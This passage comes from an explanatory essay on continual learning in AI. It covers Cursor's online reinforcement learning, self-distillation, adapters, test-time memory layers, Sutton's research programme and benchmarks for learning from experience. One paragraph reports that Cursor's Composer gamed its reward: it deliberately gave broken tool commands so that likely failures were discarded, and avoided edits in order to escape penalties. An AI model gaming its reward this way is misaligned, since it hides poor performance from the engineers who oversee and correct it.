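| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
| SDPO (self-distillation) | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

After training with REINFORCE++, the model therefore scored 8.3 points lower than it previously had on the same scenarios. The version with fixed weights dropped slightly more, presumably because newer examples in its context interfered with older ones, so fixed weights don't guarantee a stable memory. These figures cover only one kind of scenario, so they don't show whether Qwen also got worse at mathematics or translation, which would be the bigger worry for a general-purpose model. Fallah and colleagues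 cite earlier work by Luo and colleagues in which larger language models forgot more.

### Learning one thing from millions of users

Cursor gets around the shortage of data by learning the same thing from everyone who uses Tab, its autocomplete model. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

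$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model therefore earns more by suggesting something only when that chance is above 25%. If $s$ is the state of the code, $a$ the model's action and $R$ the reward, each update follows the rule

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a\mid s),$$

averaged over many requests. This is the same basic rule as in reinforcement learning before release, with users' choices replacing the automatic grader. The calculation is only correct for suggestions made by the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can collect data for the next update. In September 2025, one cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles at least 25 to 33 million requests in that time.

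The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them, so they accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$). The improvement Jain reports therefore came almost entirely from showing fewer unwanted suggestions, which makes the product less annoying but is far from learning a job.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours that turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates all the weights and tests the new version before release. In a comparison on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13% and delays fell by 10.3%.

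Composer also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor at first discarded attempts with invalid tool commands, so Composer learned to give broken commands deliberately when it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues found both problems and changed the reward. Engineers still do part of the learning, by deciding what users' behaviour means and fixing the reward when the model learns to exploit it.

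A single workplace would struggle to use this method because each reaction says so little. By a standard rule of thumb, reliably detecting a change of $\delta$ in an acceptance rate $p$ takes about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

suggestions from each version. To detect a rise from 30% to 31%, that is 33,600 suggestions per version. Cursor can collect them in minutes, whereas a host who judges ten edits a week would need about 65 years for each version. Larger improvements take far less data, and the Qwen model nearly tripled its success rate over 100 scenarios. But it had an automatic check on whether it had followed the rules, which an editor doesn't have.

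### Distilling a session into the weights

On-policy self-distillation can get much more information out of a session. It uses two copies of the same model. The teacher has the full history $C$ of the session in its context, including the host's comments. The student doesn't have the history. The student attempts a task $x$ and produces tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, and at each token training makes its probabilities more like the teacher's:

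$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\Big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\;\Big\|\;p_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid C,x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $\bar\theta$ are the teacher's weights, which stay fixed during the update. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$, measures how much two probability distributions differ. Some versions swap the order of the two distributions.

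For example, the student might choose between a jump cut and a dissolve with probabilities of 60% and 40%. The teacher, which has the host's complaint in its context, assigns them 5% and 95%. The divergence is 1.14, so training shifts the student toward the dissolve. Where the host's taste makes no difference, the two copies mostly agree, so training changes little. The model therefore learns the host's preference without having to learn the transcript itself.

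Patel thinks the method has two advantages over reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It doesn't need a grader, and it provides a comparison at every token instead of one score for the whole attempt. It works less well when the student makes an early mistake, because the teacher then has to judge a course of action it would never have taken. Patel thinks a variant in which the teacher rewrites the attempt from the mistake onwards can fix this.

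He imagines a model working for a week with a user, who then gives it a thumbs up or down. If the week went well, the model distils what it learned into its weights. This would take the user very little effort, but by approving the whole week at once, the user would also approve any bad habits the model picked up.

The student can learn only what the teacher learned from its context. Yen and colleagues found that even frontier models were poor at learning patterns from long contexts, and distillation would pass on that weakness. A developer could keep the context short by distilling every evening, but each day's teacher would then be the model trained the evening before. If the model wrongly infers on Monday that the host hates all pauses, the mistake will be in its weights on Tuesday, where it is harder to find and delete than a line in a notes file.

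The Qwen experiment gives some support to self-distillation. SDPO, which gets its training signal from written feedback, did best in all three columns. It could also reuse old conversations for longer, which a learner with little experience needs to do. The system keeps each conversation in a replay buffer and uses it for several updates. REINFORCE++ improved as conversations were kept for up to 25 updates, then became unstable, while SDPO remained stable at 50. However, the experiment tested only one type of task and one 8-billion-parameter model.

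### Why learning from one's own attempts causes less forgetting

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on answers that someone else wrote, while reinforcement learning and on-policy self-distillation train it on its own attempts. Patel expects training a model on its own attempts to do less damage. In support, Fallah and colleagues cite Mukherjee and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning updates only small parts of a network, and Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that it limits how far the model's probabilities move.

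A small example shows why this could happen. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A on 20% of attempts and by method B on 1%, and fails otherwise. Reinforcement learning can reach perfect accuracy by dropping the failures and keeping the same balance between A and B. The divergence from the original model is then

$$-\ln(0.20+0.01) = 1.56.$$

If a teacher's examples all use method B, imitating them perfectly gives a divergence of $-\ln 0.01 = 4.61$, about three times as much, for the same accuracy. A model that stays closer to its old behaviour on the new task is also likely to change less on other tasks, though this is not guaranteed.

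Cheng and colleagues' results partly fit this, since reinforcement learning harmed Gemma less than fine-tuning did but still caused some forgetting. Their Qwen experiment did not include supervised fine-tuning, and the difference in forgetting between SDPO (4.2 ± 1.2 points) and PPO (5.4 ± 1.2 points) was small relative to the uncertainty.

This protection is also harder to keep when data are scarce. A large company can collect fresh attempts from every new version of its model, but a model in one workplace has to reuse attempts made with its earlier weights. Fallah and colleagues correct for the difference between the old and current weights and limit how much an outdated attempt can change the model, but the collapse of REINFORCE++ shows that the correction has limits.

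### Changing only a few weights

Another way to limit damage is to leave the original weights alone. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds a small correction to a fixed weight matrix $W$:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. With rank 1, the smallest setting, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row, so training adjusts only 16,384 numbers. A developer can remove the adapter to get the old model back. While it is attached, it affects how the model processes every input, so it can still make the model worse at other tasks.

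Transformer compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for small changes but won't turn it into a motorcycle repair manual. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines Lab, is more optimistic in an article about them. According to Founder Park's *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了* (2026), he found that in most training after pretraining, LoRA adapters learned as efficiently as full fine-tuning and reached the same final performance. In reinforcement learning, even rank 1 was enough. Both may be right, since training after pretraining mostly refines abilities the model already has.

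Sparse memory fine-tuning makes a small change to the model's memory layer, a large table of slots. Each input activates only a few slots, and training adjusts only those that the new material activates most. Learning about one client should therefore overwrite little of what the model knows about anything else. The method aims to cause less forgetting than full fine-tuning or LoRA, but it requires a model that already has a memory layer.

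All these methods need a round of training for each lesson. Doc-to-LoRA, which Charakorn and colleagues introduced in 2026, does that work in advance. It trains a second network, $H_\phi$, to read a document $C$ and produce an adapter in one pass:

$$\Delta W_C = H_\phi(C)$$

A company could feed in a manual and use the adapted model straight away, without keeping the manual in context. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evolving Context Parameterization for Large Language Models*, tested what happens when the facts later change. They added corrections to existing documents, then asked questions without showing the model any of the text. They compared Doc-to-LoRA with context distillation, which trains a separate set of weights for each document to match a teacher model that can read it. They also ran an easier reference test, which they call the oracle. The table gives Qwen3's scores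 out of 100, with another language model judging the answers. The SQuAD questions are about encyclopaedia passages, and the QASPER questions are about research papers.

| Method | SQuAD, oracle | SQuAD, changing facts | QASPER, oracle | QASPER, changing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in context | 91.7 | – | 54.0 | – |
| Context distillation | 91.8 | 27.9 | 55.8 | 9.6 |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 64.9 | 37.3 | 15.8 | 11.0 |
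| PLUME | – | 76.8 | – | 24.5 |
| No text at all | – | 15.2 | – | 1.9 |

In the easier test, context distillation did as well as having the text available, which shows that weights can hold a document's content. Doc-to-LoRA was much faster but did considerably worse, especially on research papers. Both methods did badly when old and new facts conflicted. Counting the five most likely tokens at each step, instead of only the first, raised recall of the correct answer from 45.9% to 71.8%, so the model had often retained the current fact but ranked an outdated one higher.

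PLUME is Shi and colleagues' own remedy. It makes one adapter from the history before the correction and another from the full history, then exaggerates the difference:

$$\Delta W = \alpha\,\Delta W_{\text{full}} + \beta\,(\Delta W_{\text{full}} - \Delta W_{\text{old}})$$

PLUME also searches the stored text for a passage relevant to each question and turns the passage into an adapter. This works better, but the system still has to keep and search the documents, so it doesn't fully replace notes. An office's prices, staff and policies change, and a weight update that can't remove outdated facts would be a poor way to store them.

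### Layers that learn while the model reads

In test-time training, a model adjusts some of its weights on the input before making a prediction, whereas the methods described so far train a finished model between tasks. Test-time training needs no labels because the model can learn from the input itself, for example by predicting hidden parts of it.

Google's Titans, first published in December 2024, builds this into the network. A small memory network with weights $w$ learns to return the right value $v_t$ for each key $k_t$, and updates itself as the text arrives:

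$$s_t = \mu_t s_{t-1} - \eta_t \nabla_w \big\|f_w(k_t)-v_t\big\|^2, \qquad w_t = (1-\delta_t)\,w_{t-1} + s_t$$

An unexpected input causes a large error and therefore a large change to the memory. The term $s_t$ carries some of that change forward to later tokens, and $\delta_t$ makes old memories fade. Ordinary training beforehand teaches the model how quickly to learn and forget. Unlike a KV cache, the memory stays the same size however much the model reads. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that a version fine-tuned for the task stayed above 90% accuracy on questions that required combining facts scattered through a million tokens. The largest model in the experiments had only 760 million parameters.

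Nested Learning, from the same group, extends this idea to most of the network. In an ordinary transformer, attention adapts to every token and the rest of the network never changes during use. Hope, the group's network built on this principle, has blocks that update at different intervals. Blocks that update often pick up new material, and those that update less often should preserve it for longer.

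In one experiment, the researchers replaced the fixed blocks of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with blocks of this kind and trained it on another 15 billion tokens. The model then had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from its input. With ordinary in-context learning, it lost the first language after it was given the second. With three levels of memory, it performed almost as well as when it learned a single language.

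That is a more demanding test of retention than looking up a fact, but it doesn't show a model learning a trade. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". He said that people still have to supply neatly packaged data, whereas a human-level learner would find its own training data in new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve. The work's lead author, Ali Behrouz, also doubted that it was enough when an investor asked him how close it had come to solving continual learning.

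### One model for everyone or a copy for each workplace

Cursor updates its models from use, but every user gets the same model. The model can learn preferences that programmers share, such as disliking interruptions, but not ones that differ between them. If half the users want long explanations and half want short ones, a shared reward trains the model towards both. Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations.

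Giving every company its own weights makes a model more expensive to run, because a data centre normally serves many users together with one set of weights. A thousand full copies of Llama 3 70B would occupy 140 terabytes, ten times the fast memory of the Nvidia cabinet that could hold one worker's long history. A thousand adapters, each with 0.3% as many weights as the full model, would need only 420 gigabytes. Founder Park reports that the hosting company Fireworks AI already runs hundreds of adapters on one base model and picks one for each request. Hope would be much harder to serve this way, since almost all its weights can change in each session.

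Several companies now sell tools for training separate copies of a model. UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises \$45M in Series A round* describes a service that retrains open models on feedback from a client's users, with lawyers or doctors setting the standard for good work. Its clients include Harvey and Rogo, which sell legal and financial software to many firms, so their models may be learning a profession more than any one workplace. Snowflake's *Cortex Training*, a service in public preview, lets companies fine-tune open models on records of their own agents' work. Both are sellers' announcements, and neither gives figures for how much a model improves over months of use.

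Other releases in 2026 were labeled as continual learning but left most of the work to the customer. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling in July as a base for others to fine-tune. Mind Lab's Macaron V1 has a fixed 744-billion-parameter base and four adapters, for conversation, agent work, programming and building interfaces, and adding a skill requires training another adapter. Founder Park wrote in July that no team had yet completed the whole loop of having a model act, find the useful signal in its experience and write it back into its weights.

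Mind Lab proposes keeping facts in context or searchable memory, storing tested procedures as skill files, and training the weights only on behaviour that recurs and stays stable. The results with changing facts support this division. It would also reduce training, since an editor's model would have to learn only the host's taste, not next week's guest list.

Researchers have also begun to let models edit their own weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November 2026 experiment by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues. A 27-billion-parameter model received its own weights, some graded mathematics problems and a place to run code, but no training tools. Its best edit raised accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. It withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions, and smaller models either changed nothing or broke themselves. Each session started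 again from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate, and The Rio Times found no independent replication.

### Which side would success support?

If one of these methods produced a good AI editor, supporters of the substitution view could fairly count it as evidence, since nobody would have needed to discover how the brain learns. Cursor uses standard reinforcement learning with a different source of rewards. Self-distillation combines in-context learning with gradient descent, and it works better as the model gets better at learning from context, an ability developers already know how to improve. The method would still need more data than a person does, but computing power would make up for that.

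Supporters of the new-mechanism view could point out that the strong form of the substitution claim relied on a model whose weights stay fixed while it works. If models became good colleagues only once their weights changed on the job, then the fixed model lacked something. Patel's current position predicts this outcome, and it would also fit Byrnes's view.

Much of this is a disagreement about what "present methods" includes. A more useful comparison would give one copy of a model all the notes and context it can use, and let another copy update its weights from the same work. If the two remained equally good, the updates would only be a more efficient way of storing what in-context learning had already achieved. The distillation results on stable documents roughly fit this outcome. If the updated copy kept improving after the other had levelled off, because each lesson made the next one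 easier to learn, then lasting changes to the weights would provide something that longer contexts can't. The Qwen experiment suggests this second outcome, although it used a weak baseline, an 8-billion-parameter model that got worse when it saw earlier examples.

Sutton's more radical claim would do badly in either case, since the successful learner would have started as a language model.

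## Proposals for a different kind of learner

Sutton wants a learner that doesn't start as a language model and never finishes its training. He told Sequoia Capital that he finds the term "continual learning" odd, because people and animals have always acted and learned at the same time. Byrnes would start from what the brain does. Both describe an agent that pursues rewards, learns how its surroundings work and keeps learning for as long as it runs.

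### One unbroken stream of experience

*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022) sets out Sutton's programme in twelve steps. At every moment, the agent observes, acts, receives a reward and updates what it knows, and nobody resets the world so that it can try again. Any methods it has for building its own concepts or setting itself subtasks also run all the time.

Such an agent can't wait for a project to end before learning from it. In temporal-difference learning, which Sutton introduced in 1988, an agent learns from changes in its own predictions. Let $V(s)$ be its estimate of the total reward still to come from situation $s$. After each step, it makes the update

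$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\big[\,r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,\big].$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward the agent has just received, $\gamma$ makes distant rewards count for less, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The term in brackets is the difference between what the agent expects now and what it expected a moment ago.

Suppose an AI editor expects an episode to earn 6 points on release. The host laughs at a rough cut, and the editor now expects 8. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, its estimate for the earlier situation rises to 6.2 before it receives any points. This works only if the editor has already learned that laughter predicts a good result. A beginner's predictions are unreliable, and information about the final score takes many steps to spread back to the decisions that led to it.

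$V$ is the value function that Sutskever thinks a teenage driver has. The update is already common in AI, and the deep Q network learned from a version of it. But that network stored its experiences and replayed them in random order, whereas Sutton wants an agent to learn from each experience as it comes. According to lecture slides from the University of Alberta, deep reinforcement learning fails on small computers because it has no such store there. Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood reported in 2024 that they had made deep reinforcement learning work without a store in simulated control tasks and Atari games.

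Sutton thinks a learner should never stop learning, and his reason is the big world hypothesis. The world contains other agents as complex as the learner, so the learner can't hold a complete model of it. Its knowledge is always an approximation, and an approximation that suits one part of the world fits badly elsewhere. For example, suppose an agent can store only a straight line and has to predict the curve $y = x^2$. Near $x=1$ its best line is $y = 2x-1$, which predicts 5 at $x=3$, where the true value is 9. The agent therefore has to keep updating its line as it moves along the curve, even though the curve itself is fixed.

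This is also why Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake". He says any simulator is tiny compared with the world, and asks how anyone could generate data about what his interviewers are thinking. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. Experts would have to work out how to do this before they could produce training data, but a drone could learn it by flying.

When an interviewer pointed out that some self-driving companies train mostly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers had to keep comparing the simulator with real roads and correcting it. He accepts simulated practice but wants the agent to learn its own simulator and correct it from experience. EfficientZero already does something like this in Atari games.

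*The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of Sutton's NeurIPS talk, proposes an agent whose parts all learn continually. Each weight has its own step size, which the agent also learns. Weights that hold settled knowledge should end up with tiny step sizes, so a new example barely changes them.

The agent also creates its own abstractions in five stages. An editing agent might construct a feature such as "the host is laughing" and set itself the subtask of making that happen. It would then learn an option, which is a way of behaving with a rule for when to stop. Next, it would learn a model of what usually follows from that option, and then plan with the model. Options would let an agent plan a flight to another city without planning every movement of its legs. Javed compares them to the private names that elite athletes give to very specific moves.

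Oak is still mostly a plan. In the talk, Sutton said that some parts needed continual deep learning to work first, and that for others he had many ideas but no specific proposal. He also told Sequoia Capital that nobody in the field had learned a model and then planned with it, though he said there was probably a counterexample, and EfficientZero is one. Javed narrowed the claim to models built from abstractions that the agent had discovered on its own.

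### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Sutton's plan requires a neural network that can keep learning indefinitely. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), which Sutton co-wrote, reports that standard networks can't.

They paired up 1,000 classes of ImageNet pictures, which gives 499,500 possible tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, a network went through 1,200 small training images 250 times and then classified 200 new ones. It kept its weights for the next task, except those leading into its two output units. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so a falling score meant the network was getting worse at learning.

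The network classified up to 88% of the test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and at some step sizes it did worse. The network had trouble learning the new pairs. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, because the researchers never went back to the old ones.

They found the same problem in other settings. In one, a network learned 100 classes of pictures, five at a time, while still training on the old ones. In two others, a simulated four-legged "ant" robot learned to walk using PPO.

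| Test | Standard method | With continual backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of ImageNet classes | 88% at best on early tasks, close to a linear network by task 2,000 | Kept its ability to learn |
| 100 classes, five at a time | Ended 5% below a network trained from scratch | No loss |
| Ant, friction changes every 2 million steps | Good until the first change, then worse and worse | Little or no loss |
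| Ant, constant friction | Improved for about 3 million steps, then failed every episode after 20 million | Kept improving |

As training went on, many of the network's units stopped responding to almost anything, and others became too similar to each other. Continual backpropagation, the remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, keeps replacing the least useful units. It tracks the usefulness $u_i$ of each unit with a running average:

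$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i|\sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

Here $h_i$ is the unit's output and $w_{ik}$ are its outgoing weights. A new unit starts with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so at first it doesn't affect the network's output. The algorithm protects it from replacement for a while, since it would otherwise count as useless and be replaced immediately. Replacements are rare. In the 100-class test, the algorithm replaced one of the last layer's 512 units about every 200 updates.

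Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" by combining this algorithm with a learned step size for each weight. The experiments support only part of that claim, because they measured learning and did not test whether the network remembered what it had learned. In the 100-class test, the network kept training on all the old classes, which a deployed model usually can't do.

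It's also unclear how much of this applies to language models. Dohare and colleagues say that a systematic study of them would cost too much, so they used small networks. In another test, with scrambled pictures of digits, wider networks lost less of their ability to learn, though even the widest lost some. Penalising large weights was enough to prevent the problem with the ImageNet pairs, and developers already use a similar technique, weight decay, in language models. But the standard network in the 100-class test also used weight decay and still got worse. The researchers add that the loss may not occur over a small number of tasks, so a model that learns one job for six months might never be affected.

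### Whether deployed agents should ever stop learning

Well-known game-playing agents such as AlphaGo trained first and then competed with fixed weights. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, argue that this is a mistake for any agent that still receives a reliable reward after release and can't reach the best possible policy. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.) A checkers program that has solved the game can stop learning. Most other agents, they say, shouldn't, because four things keep changing what the agent faces:

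- Its own actions have effects. A recommendation system changes the tastes it is trying to predict.
- The environment changes for other reasons, such as the seasons, new market conditions or wear in a robot's joints.
- People change the goal, for example when a regulator adds a safety rule.
- Situations turn up that training never covered, including rare disasters that the agent may have treated as impossible.

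One of their examples is Tab, which Cursor updates several times a day. Another is an algorithm that the ride-hailing company Lyft began using in 2021, which matches drivers with passengers and learns from the results as they come in. Each match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible next. Lyft's researchers reported millions of extra rides a year and more than \$30 million in extra annual revenue. They tested the algorithm by alternating between it and another policy in live use.

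That is real online learning in a large business, though for one narrow decision with a clear measure of success. Behdin and colleagues don't compare Lyft's algorithm with a frozen copy of itself, so some of the gain may come from a better matching method rather than continued learning. They do make that kind of comparison in a small simulation of a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts, where the fixed policy eventually fails and the one that keeps learning still works.

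Robots are their third case. Policies trained in simulation often fail on a physical robot, because its friction, camera images and delays differ from the simulated ones. Better methods have cut the number of physical attempts needed to learn grasping from 580,000 to 5,000, but the robot still stops learning once it starts work. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough for AI to do complex, open-ended work with one.

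Behdin and colleagues accept that regular retraining is also a form of continual learning, but they object that engineers usually decide when it happens and what the model learns. They would rather let the agent decide both. They answer the worry that a changing agent is less safe by arguing that a fixed agent also becomes unsafe as the world changes. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy.

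Behdin and colleagues' argument is more compatible with the substitution view than its title suggests. Under the definition they use, a problem calls for continual learning only if the best available agent never settles on one policy, and this depends on which policies are available. A supporter of substitution could argue that a large model with fixed weights and a long context is already a policy that adapts to what has happened so far. Behdin and colleagues grant that in-context learning can in principle count as continual learning, but they call it an open question whether a finite context is enough for an agent to explore and to work out which of its past actions led to good results.

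*The Cell Must Go On* (Mohamed, Nekhomiazh et al., 2026) tests both fixed and continual learners in a harder environment. In its version of the online game Agar.io, the agent controls a cell that grows by absorbing food and smaller cells. As the cell grows, it moves more slowly and the agent's view zooms out, so the game changes with the agent's success. When a larger cell eats it, the agent comes back small, but the world doesn't reset.

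In one of the harder settings where PPO did learn to play, the researchers froze its policy after 32 and 48 million steps. Both frozen policies collapsed over time, as Behdin and colleagues would predict. Frozen policies did not collapse in easier settings. No method did well in the full game, including continual backpropagation and two other techniques for preserving plasticity. The researchers used standard settings for those three, so tuning might improve the results. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that keeping a network able to learn without forgetting is only part of the difficulty. An agent in this game also has to explore and to connect actions with much later results.

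### A learner modelled on the brain

Byrnes thinks the brain does model-based reinforcement learning. It learns a model of the world by predicting sensory input, uses the model to consider possible actions and plans, and favours those it expects to turn out well. Innate circuits supply the basic rewards, such as relief from hunger or the approval of other people.

He and Sutton both say that brains don't learn by directly copying correct outputs, as a language model does in pretraining. Sutton points out that a teacher can tell a pupil that the capital of France is Paris, but not which muscles to move to say it. Sutton adds that if Javed moved his mouth exactly as Sutton does, a different sound would come out. This is a good argument about bodies, but it matters less for office work, because a language model's outputs are the same kind of thing as its training text, so it can copy that text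 directly.

*The data black hole at the center of AI* credits the researcher Adam Marblestone with suggesting that the loss functions were the hardest part of this system for evolution to find. A short rule can direct a great deal of learning. For example, a baby that finds faces rewarding will spend months looking at them, and so gather data about people. Pretraining mostly uses one objective, predicting the next token, so if Marblestone is right, AI may need a richer set of objectives more than a new kind of network.

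Byrnes doubts that rewards matter this much, and rewards may also be hard to design. The LessWrong essayist thinks that a few drives, such as curiosity, may be simple enough to write down, but that researchers might need a lot of computing power to rediscover the rest.

Learned world models have produced results so far in games and simulations. DreamerV3, which Hafner and colleagues published in 2023, learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first system to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations. Tsividis and colleagues came closer to human learning speed in 2021 with a program that started with hand-written concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals. It learned simple video games almost as efficiently as people do, which supports the idea that people learn fast because of what they start with. But Sutton warned against building in human knowledge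 this way in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that methods relying on it eventually lose to general methods that improve with more computing power.

### Laboratories founded on other methods

Several researchers have left large laboratories to pursue such ideas. Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in Toronto in 2026. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton calls current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and says it needs fundamentally new ideas. Javed told Sequoia Capital that the company would start with a handful of people, most of whom have worked on these questions for years.

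The best-funded of these efforts is Ineffable Intelligence in London. Its founder, David Silver, led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises \$1B seed round to build superintelligence* reports that he wants an "endlessly learning superintelligence" that discovers the foundations of all knowledge for itself. Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver* relays an interview in which he compared human data to a fossil fuel that gave the field a remarkable shortcut, and learning from experience to a renewable source. Investors valued the company at \$5 billion by September 2026, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that the company will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

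Others have raised less and make narrower claims. Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised \$50 million*, reports that Hooker's Adaption Labs raised the money for systems that use less computing power. NeoCognition raised \$40 million for agents that become specialists by building a model of the field they work in. The company says current agents complete tasks as intended only half the time, according to The Next Web's *NeoCognition raises $40M seed to build AI agents that specialise through experience*.

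These reports cover money, staff, chips and aims, but none describes a trained system or gives a test score. The valuations show that investors take the founders seriously, but they provide very little evidence about whether the methods work.

### Scale, computing power and the advocates' replies

No learner of this kind has yet come close to a language model across a broad range of tasks. The best results are in Atari, Minecraft, simulated robotics and matching drivers with passengers. Language models can write contracts and fix software, even though they lack almost everything on Sutton's list.

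Critics can also point out that earlier claims about missing ingredients turned out to be wrong. Many researchers thought neural networks would never handle language well without explicit symbols and rules. Sutton himself told Sequoia Capital that language had always been a holdout for symbolic methods, and that neural networks' mastery of it was "totally unanticipated". If scale supplied that ingredient, it might supply others. For example, Oak has a five-stage procedure for learning to plan at several timescales, but one reader of the LessWrong essay thinks large pretrained networks already do this to some extent, because language describes both small steps and long projects.

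Sutton says that language models both confirm and contradict *The Bitter Lesson*. They succeeded because they could use enormous amounts of computing power, but they depend on human text, which is finite and records only a tiny part of the world. He estimates that skill with language makes up 20% or a quarter of intelligence. He gives no basis for the figure, and it's hard to see how anyone could measure it.

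Another objection is that a more human-like learner might need more computing power than today's models. The LessWrong essayist argues that most known ways of learning from less data require more computation. EfficientZero's imagined moves are one example. Copying the brain's learning rule may not help. Most proposed rules suit slow, noisy cells that can communicate only with their neighbours. Many require running a network several times for each update, and none has matched the usual training methods on large models.

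Byrnes expects the opposite. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could run an AI as capable and as fast as a person, and could even train it from scratch. To see how bold this is, suppose the card performs $10^{14}$ operations a second. Pretraining Llama 3 70B took about

$$6 \times (70\times10^{9}) \times (15\times10^{12}) = 6.3\times10^{24}$$

operations, which would keep the card busy for 2,000 years. Byrnes's learner would have to reach a much higher level with a tiny fraction of that. He bases his guess mainly on estimates of how much computation the brain does, and only partly on how little data people need. The essayist doubts that any algorithm could get within a factor of a thousand of his figure for training.

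Oak Lab has a similar target, a trillion-parameter model that keeps learning on 20 watts, roughly the power a brain uses. Javed admits that this is impossible with current hardware, since the memory alone would probably use more than that. Sutton estimates that if computing efficiency doubles every 18 months, it will improve about a hundredfold in ten years ($2^{120/18} \approx 100$), so a model that needs 2,000 watts today would need only 20 by then. Javed thinks the right algorithm could already use less than 2,000 watts, but neither has demonstrated this.

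When an interviewer asked why nobody does this if it's possible, Javed said the field is stuck because a new method will almost certainly do worse than language models at first, and large laboratories can't accept that when they have products to sell. Jerry Tworek helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models and left to found Core Automation. He similarly said that fundamental research of this kind was no longer possible at a company as commercial as OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*.

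This reasonably explains why no such learner can write a contract yet. It doesn't explain why continual learners do poorly in Agar.io, a game that researchers at Sutton's university adapted for them and in which they don't have to compete with a language model.

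## Direct tests of learning from experience

Most tests of language models can't show whether a model learns from experience, because the testers reset it after every question. Besides running without resets, a test of learning also needs tasks that share something a learner could discover, and feedback to discover it from. Asawa (2026), in the talk *Continual Learning Bench*, gives the example of a mathematics exam, where solving the first problem hardly helps anyone with the second. In 2026, several groups built tests that meet these requirements.

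### Separating learning from ability

A strong model might do well on the tenth task without having learned anything from the first nine. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in the paper *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore run each system twice on the same tasks. In one run it keeps its experience, and in the other they reset it before every task. The gain on task $t$ is the difference between the two scores:

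$$g_t = r_t^{\text{memory}} - r_t^{\text{reset}}$$

To compare jobs with different scoring scales, they divide the average gain by the largest gain the system could have made:

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r^{\text{memory}} - \bar r^{\text{reset}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{reset}}}$$

A system that scores 0.40 with resets and 0.55 with memory, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25%, because it improved by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60. Asawa concedes that a weak system can look good on this measure because it starts from a low score, so the benchmark also reports the plain score.

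A positive gain doesn't show that the learning would last. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent should also keep its improvements after the observations that produced them have left the context window. A model that succeeds by rereading its whole history hasn't yet been tested on this.

### Frontier agents on six jobs

Continual Learning Bench (unrelated to the similarly named *CL-bench*) has six sequences of tasks, and two or three specialists reviewed each one. In the database sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about product reviews stored under obscure table names. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, a migration renames the tables and changes some formats, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

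The last column of the table describes Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, the top-ranked system.

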